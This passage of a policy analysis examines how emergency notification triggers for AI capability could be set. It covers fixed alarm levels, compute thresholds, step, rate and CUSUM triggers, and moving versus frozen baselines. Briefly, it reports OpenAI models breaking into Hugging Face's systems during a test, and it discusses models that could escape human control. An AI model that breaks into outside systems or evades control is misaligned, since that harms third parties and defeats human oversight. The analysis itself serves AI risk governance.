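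A threshold's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold compares the model's help with "other means", which improve as capable models spread. Once novices can get good advice from a dozen existing models, a new one may add very little. It could stay under the threshold even though a novice using it is far more dangerous than any novice was in 2024. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which Karnofsky also quotes, compared the risk with "today's baseline", where "today" could mean the day the policy was written or the day the model was tested. Anthropic's present threshold for novel weapons suggests a fixed comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A notification trigger that measures added help also needs a baseline with a fixed date.

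Schuett and colleagues' survey gives some support for tying notification to fixed capability levels. It distinguishes "capability thresholds", which take the available safeguards into account, from "red lines", capabilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

| If a model exceeds | The developer should notify an independent public body | The developer should notify the government |
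|---|---|---|
| A red line | 1.35 | 1.26 |
| A capability threshold | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| A training computation threshold | 0.79 | 0.65 |

These scores are for companies reporting to public bodies, which is much less sensitive than a government warning its rival. For capability thresholds, private-sector respondents were also less keen on notifying an independent body, rating it 0.5 against 1.33 for the others. The survey dates from autumn 2024, and its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, according to the white paper. The experts also wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47), which the researchers took to mean frequently updated.

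### How far below the danger level to set the alarm

The alarm level has to allow for how far capability could rise before anyone has reacted:

alarm level = danger level − speed × (reaction time + test interval) − error allowance

Speed is the expected rise in the index per month. Reaction time is how long the recipient needs to prepare. The test interval matters because a model may pass the alarm level just after one test, and nobody will know until the next. The error allowance covers the chance that a test scores the model too low.

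In the worked example, the danger level is 180 and the evaluators test every two months. Suppose the index rises by 2.5 points a month, as in history A, and the recipient needs three months to react. The error allowance is 3.3 points, about half the width of Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5. The alarm level is then 180 − 2.5 × (3 + 2) − 3.3, or 164.2.

In the worst case, the true index is just under 167.5 when a test reads 3.3 points too low. The reported score is then just under the 164.2 threshold, so no notification follows. By the next test, two months later, the true index is about 172.5, and the score triggers a notification even if it is again 3.3 points too low. The index reaches 180 three months after that, which is exactly the reaction time.

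Three months is an assumption, and the Astra case provides one real case to compare it with. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company confirmed the capability on 1 September and released the model two days later. Hospitals and power companies therefore had 27 days between the first public warning and the release, although OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

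Even OpenAI had trouble reacting in that time. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August a significant number of training and evaluation jobs involving Astra were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI was also concerned about the model taking harmful actions by itself. Some of its other models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The warning of 7 August gave no lead time for harmful actions by Astra itself, because the model was already running inside the company. The reaction time therefore depends on the scenario. A developer can gain time to prevent misuse by customers if it delays the release, but a warning that a model could escape has to come before anyone finishes training it.

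The test interval is easier to control, but frequent tests can be rushed. Anthropic's change log records that in 2024 the company finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In the worked example, going from three months to six would lower the alarm level by 7.5 points. More careful tests might reduce the measurement error, but they could not offset that drop, because the whole error allowance is only 3.3 points.

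The least reliable part of the calculation is the estimate of how quickly models are approaching the danger level. Anthropic's early policy called for a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, which served a similar purpose to the gap between the alarm level and the danger level. In 2024 the company reported that its evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Setting an alarm level therefore requires a record of past progress, which a fixed danger level does not, because someone has to estimate the speed of approach.

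### When progress is faster than expected

If progress is faster than the assumed speed, the warning comes later than planned. The formula also gives the shortest possible lead time at any actual speed:

shortest lead time = assumed speed × (reaction time + test interval) / actual speed − test interval

At the assumed 2.5 points a month, this is three months. At 5 points a month it is only two weeks, because the index covers the same distance in half the time while the test interval stays the same. At history B's 6 points a month it is two or three days. Restoring the three months at that rate would require lowering the alarm level to 146.7.

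| | Alarm level of 164.2 | Alarm level of 146.7 |
|---|---|---|
| History A | Month 6, with six months of lead time | Month 0, with twelve months |
| History B | Month 4, with one month | Month 0, with five months |
| History C | Month 8, thirty months before the danger level | Month 0, thirty-eight months before |

The higher alarm level works well in history A, where it gives six months' notice. In history B it gives only one month, and only because the tests happened to be well timed. Every fixed alarm level has an assumed speed of progress built into it, even if the parties picked the number without a formula.

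Such an assumption can go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Suppose two governments had agreed on an alarm level shortly before then, using the pace at the time and the same three-month reaction time and two-month test interval. After the acceleration, the guaranteed lead time would have fallen to 19 days, and nothing in the text of their agreement would have shown this.

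The biggest weakness of the fixed level is that it requires no notification while this happens. History B's first jump of 12 points takes the index only to 162, which is below the 164.2 threshold. An official who saw the scores would want to ask what had happened, but by the time the rule requires a notification, two of the three available months have passed. A jump from a lower score could be worse. At 8 points a month, one test could show 164 and the next 180, so the first notification would arrive at the same time as the danger.

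Lowering the alarm level to 146.7 gives history B five months to react, the most that any rule could give from the start of the example. But all three histories begin at 150, so each triggers a notification on the first day. After that, the alarm stays on whether a developer's models are quickly approaching 180 or its progress has nearly stopped. In history C, it stays on for more than three years.

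Setting several fixed levels is a better answer, and Schuett and colleagues' experts favoured multiple tiers of capability thresholds (0.90). Each level triggers a new notification, and the time between notifications gives the recipient a rough idea of how fast capabilities are advancing. OpenAI's High and Critical levels worked a little like this for cyberattacks. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out Critical. Anyone who took the February release as an early warning had far longer to prepare than the 27 days in August. But the levels have to be close enough together to catch a jump, and each extra level adds another notification when progress is slow.

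### Training computation as a fixed threshold

A threshold on training computation, like the European Union's 10^25 operations, avoids several of these difficulties. Because the developer knows the figure in advance, there is no test interval and little measurement error. An outsider may be able to check it from the chips and electricity used. A US executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22.

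The trouble is that the same amount of computation yields a more capable model every year, as developers find better training methods and better data. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the computation needed for a given capability after t years is:

computation needed = original computation / g^t

Anthropic's policy uses a threefold yearly gain as an illustration. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^25 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later and would fall under the draft agreement's cap soon after. With a sixfold yearly gain, the number of operations needed would fall tenfold in about 15 months. A developer could then reach the capability that the 10^25 threshold was meant to catch while staying well below it.

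This ageing is already visible at the higher figure. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. The old American threshold would have missed these models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computation, because dangerous models may soon be within reach of computers that nobody monitors. One reply pointed out that the disclosure covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may well have used more. That is a fair correction, but the threshold is still inadequate because a warning system has to catch more than the single largest model.

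A computation threshold also becomes too broad over time. As developers spend more, routine models pass it too, and notifications no longer single out the most advanced systems. A fixed number can therefore miss small, efficient models that are dangerous while triggering notifications about large ones that are not. Lowering the threshold every year would catch the small models but produce even more unnecessary notifications. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft takes the more drastic step of also restricting research that would make training more efficient. That would keep the threshold useful for longer, but it would require far more of governments than a duty to send a warning.

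The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey disagreed about computation thresholds more than about anything else. They only weakly supported having any (0.28), but agreed fairly firmly that computation alone should not determine whether a model poses an unacceptable risk (1.20). Using computation to select models for closer examination scored 0.68, though private-sector respondents leaned slightly against it. OpenAI now has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with legal requirements, that uses the computation thresholds in the law, while its separate Preparedness Framework does not. For emergency notification, computation is probably most useful for deciding which models to test before they are finished, with the test results determining whether to raise the alarm.

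## Setting a trigger on the size or speed of a change

A relative trigger can catch a jump that stays below a fixed alarm level, such as the first jump in history B. But the parties have to decide what counts as a change, over what period to measure it, and what to compare it with.

### Step, rate and break in pace

The simplest relative trigger uses a step, the gain from one model to the next:

step = new model's score − highest earlier score

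The worked example's 8-point rule is a step trigger. It should compare a new model's score with the developer's highest earlier score, not the latest one, because developers often follow a large model with a smaller, cheaper one. If a developer's models score 160, 148 and 161 in turn, the third is 13 points above its predecessor but only one point above the developer's previous best.

The parties also have to agree whether to measure a jump from the developer's own last model or from the best existing model by any developer. A developer that is catching up can gain 20 points on its own last model and still trail the leaders, so its release would count as a large jump only under the first comparison. A rival government might still want to hear about it, but more to follow the race than to be warned of new danger.

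A rate takes account of time:

rate = (score now − score at the start of the window) / length of the window

A break in pace is a change in the rate itself. To measure it, an analyst splits the record at a chosen date or model, fits a straight line to the scores on each side, and compares the slopes:

slope ratio = slope after the break / slope before the break

A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. A ratio suits developers that cannot use a common scale, but its weakness is that it depends on where the record is split. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on Anthropic's use of the method, gives ratios from 1.86 to 4.28 for the same new model, depending on which earlier model marks the break. A party allowed to pick the break afterwards could therefore often decide whether it has to notify.

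In one analysis, Epoch AI used a statistical criterion to determine whether the data justified a break in the trend, and where. This removes discretion over the break but requires a long record. One of Epoch's four measures, a programming test, had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models such as o1 arrived. Epoch found no acceleration on that test but warned that the short record limited its power to detect one.

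A slope ratio can also make a single jump look like a faster pace. Suppose the index rose at history A's rate of 2.5 points a month before month 0, and the analyst splits the record at month 0. At month 2, histories B and C both have a ratio of 2.4. The ratio stays at 2.4 in history B but falls in history C to 1.3 at month 4 and 0.9 at month 6, as later scores show that the jump was a one-off.

### The cost of a longer or shorter window

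A short window makes a rate noisy. The margin on the rate is the margin on the difference between two scores, about 4.5 points on the ECI, divided by the length of the window. A long window reduces the noise but mixes new progress with old. If the pace changes suddenly and stays at its new value, the delay before the trigger fires is:

delay = window × (firing rate − old pace) / (new pace − old pace)

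Suppose again that the index had been rising by 2.5 points a month, and that a rate of 4 points a month triggers notification. In History B, the index rises by 6 points a month, so the delay is 43% of the window, plus any wait for the next test. The table shows the results with a test every two months.

| Window | Margin on the rate, points a month | History B | History C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 | Month 2, with three months of lead time | False alarm at month 2 |
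| 6 months | 0.8 | Month 4, with one month | No notification |
| 12 months | 0.4 | Month 6, one month after the crossing | No notification |

The two-month window gives the same results as the 8-point step rule, since 4 points a month for two months is 8 points. The table does not show that measurement error alone would set off the two-month trigger at about one test in seven, or nearly once a year, even if the true pace stayed at 2.5 points a month. With a six-month window, the chance is below one in a thousand.

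Raising the firing level also makes chance alarms less frequent. At 5 points a month, the two-month window would give a chance alarm in about one test in 27, and it would still catch history B at month 2. But a lasting acceleration to 4.5 points a month, nearly double the old pace, would usually go unreported. With the six-month window, the higher level would delay the notification on history B until month 6, after the crossing. The parties therefore have to choose the firing level and the window together. They could also use two windows, a short one with a high firing level for sudden jumps and a long one with a lower level for lasting changes.

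The slope ratio involves the same trade-off. If the later line is based on two tests two months apart, the margin of error on the ratio is about 0.9 either way, even if the earlier slope is known exactly. A measured ratio of 2 could then mean almost no change in slope. With four tests over six months, the margin falls to about 0.3, but in history B the index passes 180 before the fourth test.

### Why release dates distort a step

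A step trigger does not account for the time between releases, so its results depend on how often developers release models. Suppose the index rises steadily by 30 points a year and the trigger is 8 points per release.

| Releases a year | Step at each release | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Every time |
| 2 | 15 | Every time |
| 3 | 10 | Every time |
| 4 | 7.5 | Never |
| 6 | 5 | Never |
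| 12 | 2.5 | Never |

Progress is identical in every row. A developer could stay under the trigger by splitting one large release into several small ones, and might do so for commercial reasons without meaning to avoid the trigger.

Frequent testing has the same effect. If evaluators tested history B every month instead of every two, each step would be 6 points and the 8-point trigger would never fire, even though the index would rise 72 points a year. More frequent testing makes a fixed threshold work better, but it can stop a step trigger from firing unless someone lowers the firing level to match.

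Dividing by time removes most, but not all, of this problem. Records built from releases commonly carry the best score forward until a better model appears. Epoch AI points out that more frequent releases then look like faster progress, even if nothing else has changed. It avoids this by drawing a straight line from each record-setting release to the next. That works for a historical study but not for a live warning, because the next release has not happened yet. A better solution for a notification rule is to test each developer's best internal model on fixed dates, whether or not it has been released. The rule would still need a separate way to detect small steps that add up over several dates.

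### The case for a relative trigger

A relative trigger does not require the United States and China to agree on what level of capability is dangerous. Both could accept that a doubling in the pace of AI progress warrants a notification, even if one thinks the danger is years away and the other thinks it has already arrived. With a fixed threshold, they would have to settle that disagreement first, and each would have reasons to prefer a number that suited its own developers.

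A relative trigger on a broad index can also fire on capabilities nobody has listed. Fixed thresholds cover the threats their designers thought of, such as known pathogens or attacks on well-protected software, but not the kind that OpenAI's chief scientist expected but could not name. A jump in the index would at least give a government a reason to investigate, though a narrow advance might not move the index enough to set off the trigger.

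The most useful thing about a change of pace is what it does to estimates of the time left:

time left = (danger level − current score) / pace

At month 0 of the worked example, an official who expected 2.5 points a month would have estimated 12 months until the score reached the danger level of 180. Two months later the official would expect to have ten months left, but in history B the score is 18 points short and rising 6 points a month, which leaves three months. These figures depend on the danger level, but if the pace doubles and stays doubled, the time left from the current score halves whatever that level is. A government that receives notice of a doubling can therefore shorten its own plans without accepting anyone else's estimate of the danger level.

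OpenAI's Preparedness Framework raises a related concern that a major acceleration in AI research could bring new capabilities and risks faster than the company's present oversight could identify them. This is an argument for warning about speed itself, because people would have less time to notice a dangerous capability.

The estimate of time left is accurate only if the new pace continues. In history C it doesn't, so an official who had cut the estimate to three months would have been wrong by about three years.

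### Large proportional rises from a low level

The main argument against a relative trigger is that a large percentage increase from a very low starting point can still be small in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that the risk an AI system adds to an existing danger should be expressed in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In a country with 100,000 fatal heart attacks and one fatal shark attack a year, the first rise would mean 5,000 more deaths a year and the second one more death every 20 years.

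The same thing can happen in a test of how much a model helps novices make a weapon. Suppose one model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, and another raises it from 10% to 15%. The first model triples the rate but adds only two successes per thousand attempts, while the second raises it by half and adds 50. A trigger set at a doubling would fire on the first model but not the second, so a trigger for this kind of test should use percentage points.

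Koessler and colleagues are writing about risk, so their argument is harder to apply to general measures of capability. On the ECI, a percentage rise has no meaning, and a rise in points is already an absolute increase, but in capability rather than in harm. A 12-point jump from 90 to 102 may add almost no danger. For time horizons, a doubling is a sensible unit of progress, but a doubling from one minute to two adds much less danger than one from 32 hours to 64. A trigger on a general measure therefore needs some information about the level as well, even if it uses absolute rather than proportional increases. This is the main reason to consider a hybrid trigger.

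Koessler and colleagues also find it unclear what baseline the extra risk should be compared with. It could be a world without current AI systems or a world with them. A world with them could include the company's own models or only its competitors'. Koessler and colleagues also ask whether to count models that competitors are expected to release. If companies counted them, each might take more risk because it assumed the others would. A developer could use a similar excuse to avoid a relative trigger if it could subtract its rivals' expected progress from its own.

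They suggest that crossing a risk threshold should inform a decision rather than settle it, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. For example, crossing the threshold could require the company to notify its board or the regulator. A jump in a general index is also weak evidence of harm, so notification is a more proportionate response to it than a halt.

### Rules on change and pace in developers' policies

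Three leading developers have such rules in their voluntary safety policies. The rules trigger tests, safeguards or a halt in development, but not a warning to anyone abroad.

| Developer | What triggers the rule | Compared with | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months' worth of improvements after pretraining | The last fully tested model | A full round of tests |
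| Anthropic, current | Double the pace of progress, plausibly because of AI | The expected pace, and the fastest extended pace without much help from AI | Stronger safeguards, and in some cases outside review |
| OpenAI, "Critical" self-improvement | Five times the pace, for several months | 2024 | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A substantial acceleration of AI progress | "Historical rates" | Stronger security |

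The fourfold rule comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Effective compute combines the amount of training computation with the efficiency of the training method, so a fourfold rise can come from more chips, better methods or both. Anthropic's later policy gives a ninefold rise a year as an example of ordinary progress. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month condition would usually be met first. The fourfold condition would bring the tests forward only if effective compute grew more than sixteenfold a year.

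Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, requires a risk report every three to six months and an additional analysis when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The company therefore still responds to jumps, but decides case by case how large a jump must be to require the additional analysis.

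The February policy also had a threshold on pace, which the company described as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers found this ambiguous. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in overall capabilities, not a doubling of researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress.

The current text adds a numerical example. If ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, double the pace multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9), because two years of progress happen in one. Doubling the multiplier instead would give 18, which is only about 32% faster than normal. An agreement between governments would need a similar example, because the two readings of "double the pace" give such different results.

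Anthropic also requires that the automation of research could plausibly account for much of the doubling. This condition suits a threshold about automated research, but it would be a mistake in an emergency trigger. Acceleration leaves a recipient less time to prepare, whatever its cause, and arguing about the cause would use up some of that time. Outsiders would also struggle to verify the cause. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

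OpenAI's rule is stricter about what counts as an acceleration. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as that from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks. The faster pace has to last for several months. The framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising it, but two weeks later OpenAI still applied it to Astra's cyber capabilities.

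The LessWrong post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* criticises this rule for firing too late. If "several months" means six, a developer working at five times the old pace makes two and a half years of ordinary progress before the rule applies, which the post rounds to three. In the worked example, five times history A's pace is 12.5 points a month. At that rate the index rises from 150 to 180 in less than two and a half months, so any developer fast enough to qualify would pass the danger level before the waiting period ended.

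The post also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or "several months", and that a fivefold acceleration might be within the measurement error. The last objection seems too strong. The post cites Epoch's estimate that the efficiency of pretraining doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months, a range of about threefold. If the old and new paces had independent errors of that size, a measured fivefold acceleration could really be anything from about 2.2 to 11 times, which is imprecise but still clearly an acceleration. A measured doubling, as in Anthropic's rule, could be anything from 0.9 to 4.5 times, so there might be no acceleration at all. Anthropic's lower multiple gives an earlier warning but needs a more precise measure, such as a broad index with a longer window.

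In a comparison of the 2025 policies, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, says Google DeepMind's first acceleration level covers models that substantially accelerate AI progress beyond historical rates. The rule doesn't specify a multiple or which historical period to compare against, so two parties could look at the same record and disagree about whether it applied.

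### A named year turns speed into a fixed level

OpenAI's rule is an absolute threshold on speed, although it works as a relative trigger on capability. The rule uses a multiple of the 2024 pace, which is now fixed. If a generation took 20 weeks then, "five times the 2024 pace" means one generation every four weeks, and it will mean the same in 2030.

A rule that compares the pace with that of a fixed base year has the usual strengths and weaknesses of a fixed level. If the pace rises by 30% a year, it will be more than double the original pace in the third year, whereas a comparison with the previous year would give a ratio of 1.3 every time, never 2. But once the ordinary pace has passed the limit, the alarm stays on and cannot signal further acceleration. The parties would then have to amend the rule or choose a new base year.

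Anthropic's threshold originally used the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. It now requires the new pace to be at least double both the fastest extended pace without significant help from AI and the expected pace. The first baseline is nearly fixed, because help from AI is becoming hard to avoid. It also has to cover at least three model generations, so one lucky release cannot raise it. The expected pace can change. Suppose a developer's fastest extended pace without significant help from AI was 2.5 points a month, but it now expects 4 because it has bought more chips. The threshold would then be 8 points a month instead of 5, and history B, at 6, would not qualify. A developer could therefore raise its own threshold by forecasting faster progress, which is a good reason to leave forecasts out of the baseline in a notification rule.

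## Keeping small steps from adding up unnoticed

The 8-point trigger misses history A's steady climb to 180 because it compares each score with the one before. The 5-point gain at month 2, which nobody had to report, is part of the baseline by month 4.

Evaluators update a moving baseline as new models appear, while a frozen baseline stays tied to a named date or model. A moving baseline is sensible for catching sudden jumps, which stand out best against the recent past. But it leaves a steady climb made of small steps unreported, however capable the models become and whether or not a developer has split a large gain on purpose.

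A baseline can also move because of rivals' releases. If developers compare each new model with the best one on the market, they can together make a large advance without triggering a notification. Suppose two developers take turns releasing the leading model, each time 4 points ahead of the other. One scores 150, 158, 166, 174 and 182, and the other scores 154, 162, 170 and 178. If each developer compares a new model with its own last one, every release after its first is a jump of 8 points and triggers a notification. If each compares it with the best model anyone offers, no release adds more than 4 points, and the leading score passes 180 without a notification.

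### Marginal risk and the companies' reasons for using it

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines what happens when that baseline is a competitor's model. It reports that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025 referred to such a comparison, explicitly or implicitly.

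| Developer | What it compares its model with | What the comparison affects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival's model past a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own safeguards |
| OpenAI | A rival's model past a threshold without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could adjust its own safeguards, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Public models with weaker security | The recommended level of security |
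| Meta | Whether the threat could occur without this particular model | Whether the model meets the "critical" threshold |
| Microsoft | Available tools, including open-weight models | The overall assessment of risk |
| Amazon | Publicly available research and tools, which might include other models | Whether the model meets the threshold |

Meta's and Amazon's wording matters most for a notification trigger because their thresholds include the comparison. A trigger copied from Meta's would not fire for a model that was only as dangerous as one already on the market. Anthropic and OpenAI make the comparison later, when they decide on safeguards, so such a model could still cross their thresholds and set off a warning.

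Anthropic argued that if another developer had already released a dangerous model without proper safeguards, lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. OpenAI argued that such a release would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It promised to confirm the facts rigorously, acknowledge any change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Williams and colleagues suspect the companies have another reason, not given in any framework, which is that safeguards take money and time and a company may not want to be the only one spending them.

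The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) makes the industry's case against what it calls a static historical standard, such as a threshold fixed in 2023 and never adjusted. Such a standard could handicap a careful developer if others went ahead with weaker safeguards, and developers might be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international rules. Threats also change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

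These arguments are strongest for one release considered alone. Holding back a model may achieve little if a terrorist can already use an equally capable one, but Williams and colleagues point out that this is true only if the terrorist knows about the other model, can switch to it easily and would gain nothing from using both. The company must also judge its rival's model correctly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold, and it would presumably know less about anyone else's. The argument is weaker still for models that act by themselves, because if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second such model roughly doubles the total risk.

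Even with perfect judgement, small additions accumulate. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same point about baselines that include the most dangerous models already available, against which each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose each release raises the existing risk by 10%, and its developer accepts that increase. After 25 releases, the risk is almost eleven times its original size.

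Open-weight models make the problem harder to undo, because nobody can recall them and each release permanently raises the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that a developer should not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with its own previous one. The paper calls this comparison "a slippery slope" and warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially.

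*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions a similar principle in European transport regulation, that a new system must add no more risk than the existing state of the art. Under that principle risk stays level or falls, whereas the AI version allows a small increase each time and then makes the result the new standard. The paper nevertheless lists the choice of baseline as an unsolved problem, partly because developers do not share one.

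Marginal risk is a poor basis for a warning, even if it is useful for deciding on safeguards. A health ministry preparing for a biological attack needs to know what the attacker could do with the best model available, not which company made the latest small gain in capability. A rival's equally capable model is therefore no reason to withhold a notification if nobody has sent one, though a second notification adds less if that model has already prompted one.

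### Freezing the baseline

The simplest fix is to keep the baseline from moving, as some developers have done for biological threats. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, Anthropic's threshold in May 2025 compared a model's help with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI's compared it with the tools available in 2021. Setting a baseline year prevents what the brief calls a "shifting goalpost". Google DeepMind's baseline does shift, because it compares a model's help with "other means", which improve over time.

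In the worked example, the parties could require notification when the index is 15 points above its level at month 0. That level was 150, so the rule is:

score − 150 ≥ 15, which is the same as score ≥ 165

The rule fires at month 6 on history A, month 4 on history B and month 8 on history C, the same months as the alarm level of 164.2, because a rise measured from a frozen level is equivalent to an absolute threshold. Freezing the baseline catches the steady climb, but the trigger is no longer relative and loses the early warning at month 2 on history B.

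The wording still has practical effects. Two governments that disagree about which level is dangerous may find it easier to agree on "15 points above today's best model" than on 165, even though both mean the same thing today. The two versions can also diverge later. If Epoch AI refits its index and the month-0 model moves from 150 to 153, a threshold tied to that model moves to 168, while the bare number stays at 165 and becomes stricter without anyone having decided that it should. It is therefore better to tie the threshold to a named model.

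The named model should be the best one from any developer on the chosen date. If each developer used its own model instead, a developer whose model started at 130 would have to send an emergency notification at 145, a level the leaders had already passed.

### Adding up the excess

Another repair keeps the steps but stops discarding the small ones. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) is a running total of increases beyond the expected ones:

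new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + step − allowance)

The allowance is the rise that the parties accept at each test without comment. With an allowance of 3 points and an alarm at a total of 8, the three histories give these totals:

| Month | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 (alarm) |
| History B | 9 (alarm) | 18 | 27 | 36 |
| History C | 9 (alarm) | 7 | 5 | 3 |

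The CUSUM fires on history A at month 8, when the index is at 170, which gives four months of lead time. It fires on history B at month 2, the same month as the 8-point step trigger. It also gives the same false alarm on history C, though the total is back below 8 at the next test.

The rule that the total cannot fall below zero keeps a quiet period from delaying a later alarm. Without the rule, ten tests with no progress would bring the total to −30, and if the index then began to rise by 12 points per test, the alarm would take ten months to fire instead of two.

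The total is also the largest amount by which the index's rise from any earlier test to the present has exceeded 3 points per test. The parties therefore don't have to choose a starting date, which was the weak point of the slope ratio. Measurement errors don't accumulate either, because a score that is too high makes one step too large and the next too small by the same amount.

Choosing the allowance is harder. In *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, a study of how to spot disease outbreaks, Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008) set it halfway between the ordinary level and the level they most wanted to detect. An allowance of 3 fits that rule if 1 point per test is ordinary progress and 5 points is worth a warning. If the parties regard 5 points as ordinary and 12 as alarming, the same rule gives 8.5, and history A never triggers a warning. The parties cannot use statistics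 to decide which allowance is right. By accepting an allowance of 3, they agree that progress of up to 18 points a year needs no warning from this trigger.

This leaves a gap that can't be seen in the three histories. In the next table, the index starts at 150 and rises by the same amount at every test.

| Rise per test | CUSUM fires | Index at that point | Lead time before 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
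| 3 points | Never | | None |
| 4 points | Month 16 | 182 | None, one month late |
| 5 points | Month 8 | 170 | Four months |
| 6 points | Month 6 | 168 | Four months |
| 12 points | Month 2 | 162 | Three months |

A climb of 4 points per test reaches the danger level in 15 months without an alarm, and a climb of 3 points does so in 20. The CUSUM misses a much narrower range of climbs than the 8-point step trigger does. But with any allowance above zero, the index can still pass 180 unnoticed if it rises slowly enough, and only a fixed level protects against that.

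The allowance also has to stay fixed. Suppose the parties re-estimate it at every test as the average of the last three steps, and the index had been rising by 5 points per test before month 0. In history A, each step of 5 is then cancelled by an allowance of 5, so the total stays at zero and the alarm never fires. In history B, the first step brings the total only to 7, so the alarm comes at month 4 instead of month 2. Re-estimating has the advantage of avoiding the false alarm on history C, but it does so by treating whatever has happened recently as normal.

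### Slow losses from nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they check whether anyone is stealing plutonium. At a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, they calculate a material balance for each period:

balance = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If nothing is missing, the true balance is zero, but measurement errors make the calculated one fluctuate. Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, report that large reprocessing plants typically calculate a balance every 10 to 30 days. The usual rule is to raise an alarm when the balance exceeds two to three standard deviations of its measurement error.

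This rule suits abrupt diversion, in which a thief takes a large amount at once. Burr and colleagues note that detection is less likely in a protracted diversion, in which the thief takes a little in each period. Suppose the stolen amount equals ten standard deviations of a single period's error, the alarm is set at three, and the errors in different periods are independent. A theft in one period is almost certain to set off the alarm. If the thief spreads it evenly over ten periods, the chance of any alarm is only 21%. An inspector who tested the ten-period total instead, with the same overall risk of a false alarm, would catch the theft 83% of the time.

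But the inspector has to wait for the tenth period, which could be most of a year. The CUSUM avoids this wait by checking the running total every period. E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and nuclear specialists call it Page's test. Cipiti, Durán and colleagues (2011), in *Fully Integrated Safeguards and Security for Reprocessing Plant Monitoring*, built it into a computer model of a plant and tested it against both abrupt and protracted diversions. Burr and Hamada (2014), in *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data*, applied a joint CUSUM test to protracted diversions.

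The measures these researchers use to judge detectors are as useful as the detectors themselves. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compared Page's test with two alternatives on the expected time to detect a loss and the chance of catching an abrupt one. A test that does well on one measure may do badly on the other, so designers of an AI trigger should ask for both. Mallik and Reeves (2009), in *Sequential Methods to Detect Material Losses*, looked for the test that minimises the most a thief could expect to take. The equivalent for an AI trigger is the furthest the index could rise before the alarm, whatever path progress takes. The CUSUM in the worked example puts no limit on that rise, because the index can gain 3 points per test forever without setting off the alarm.

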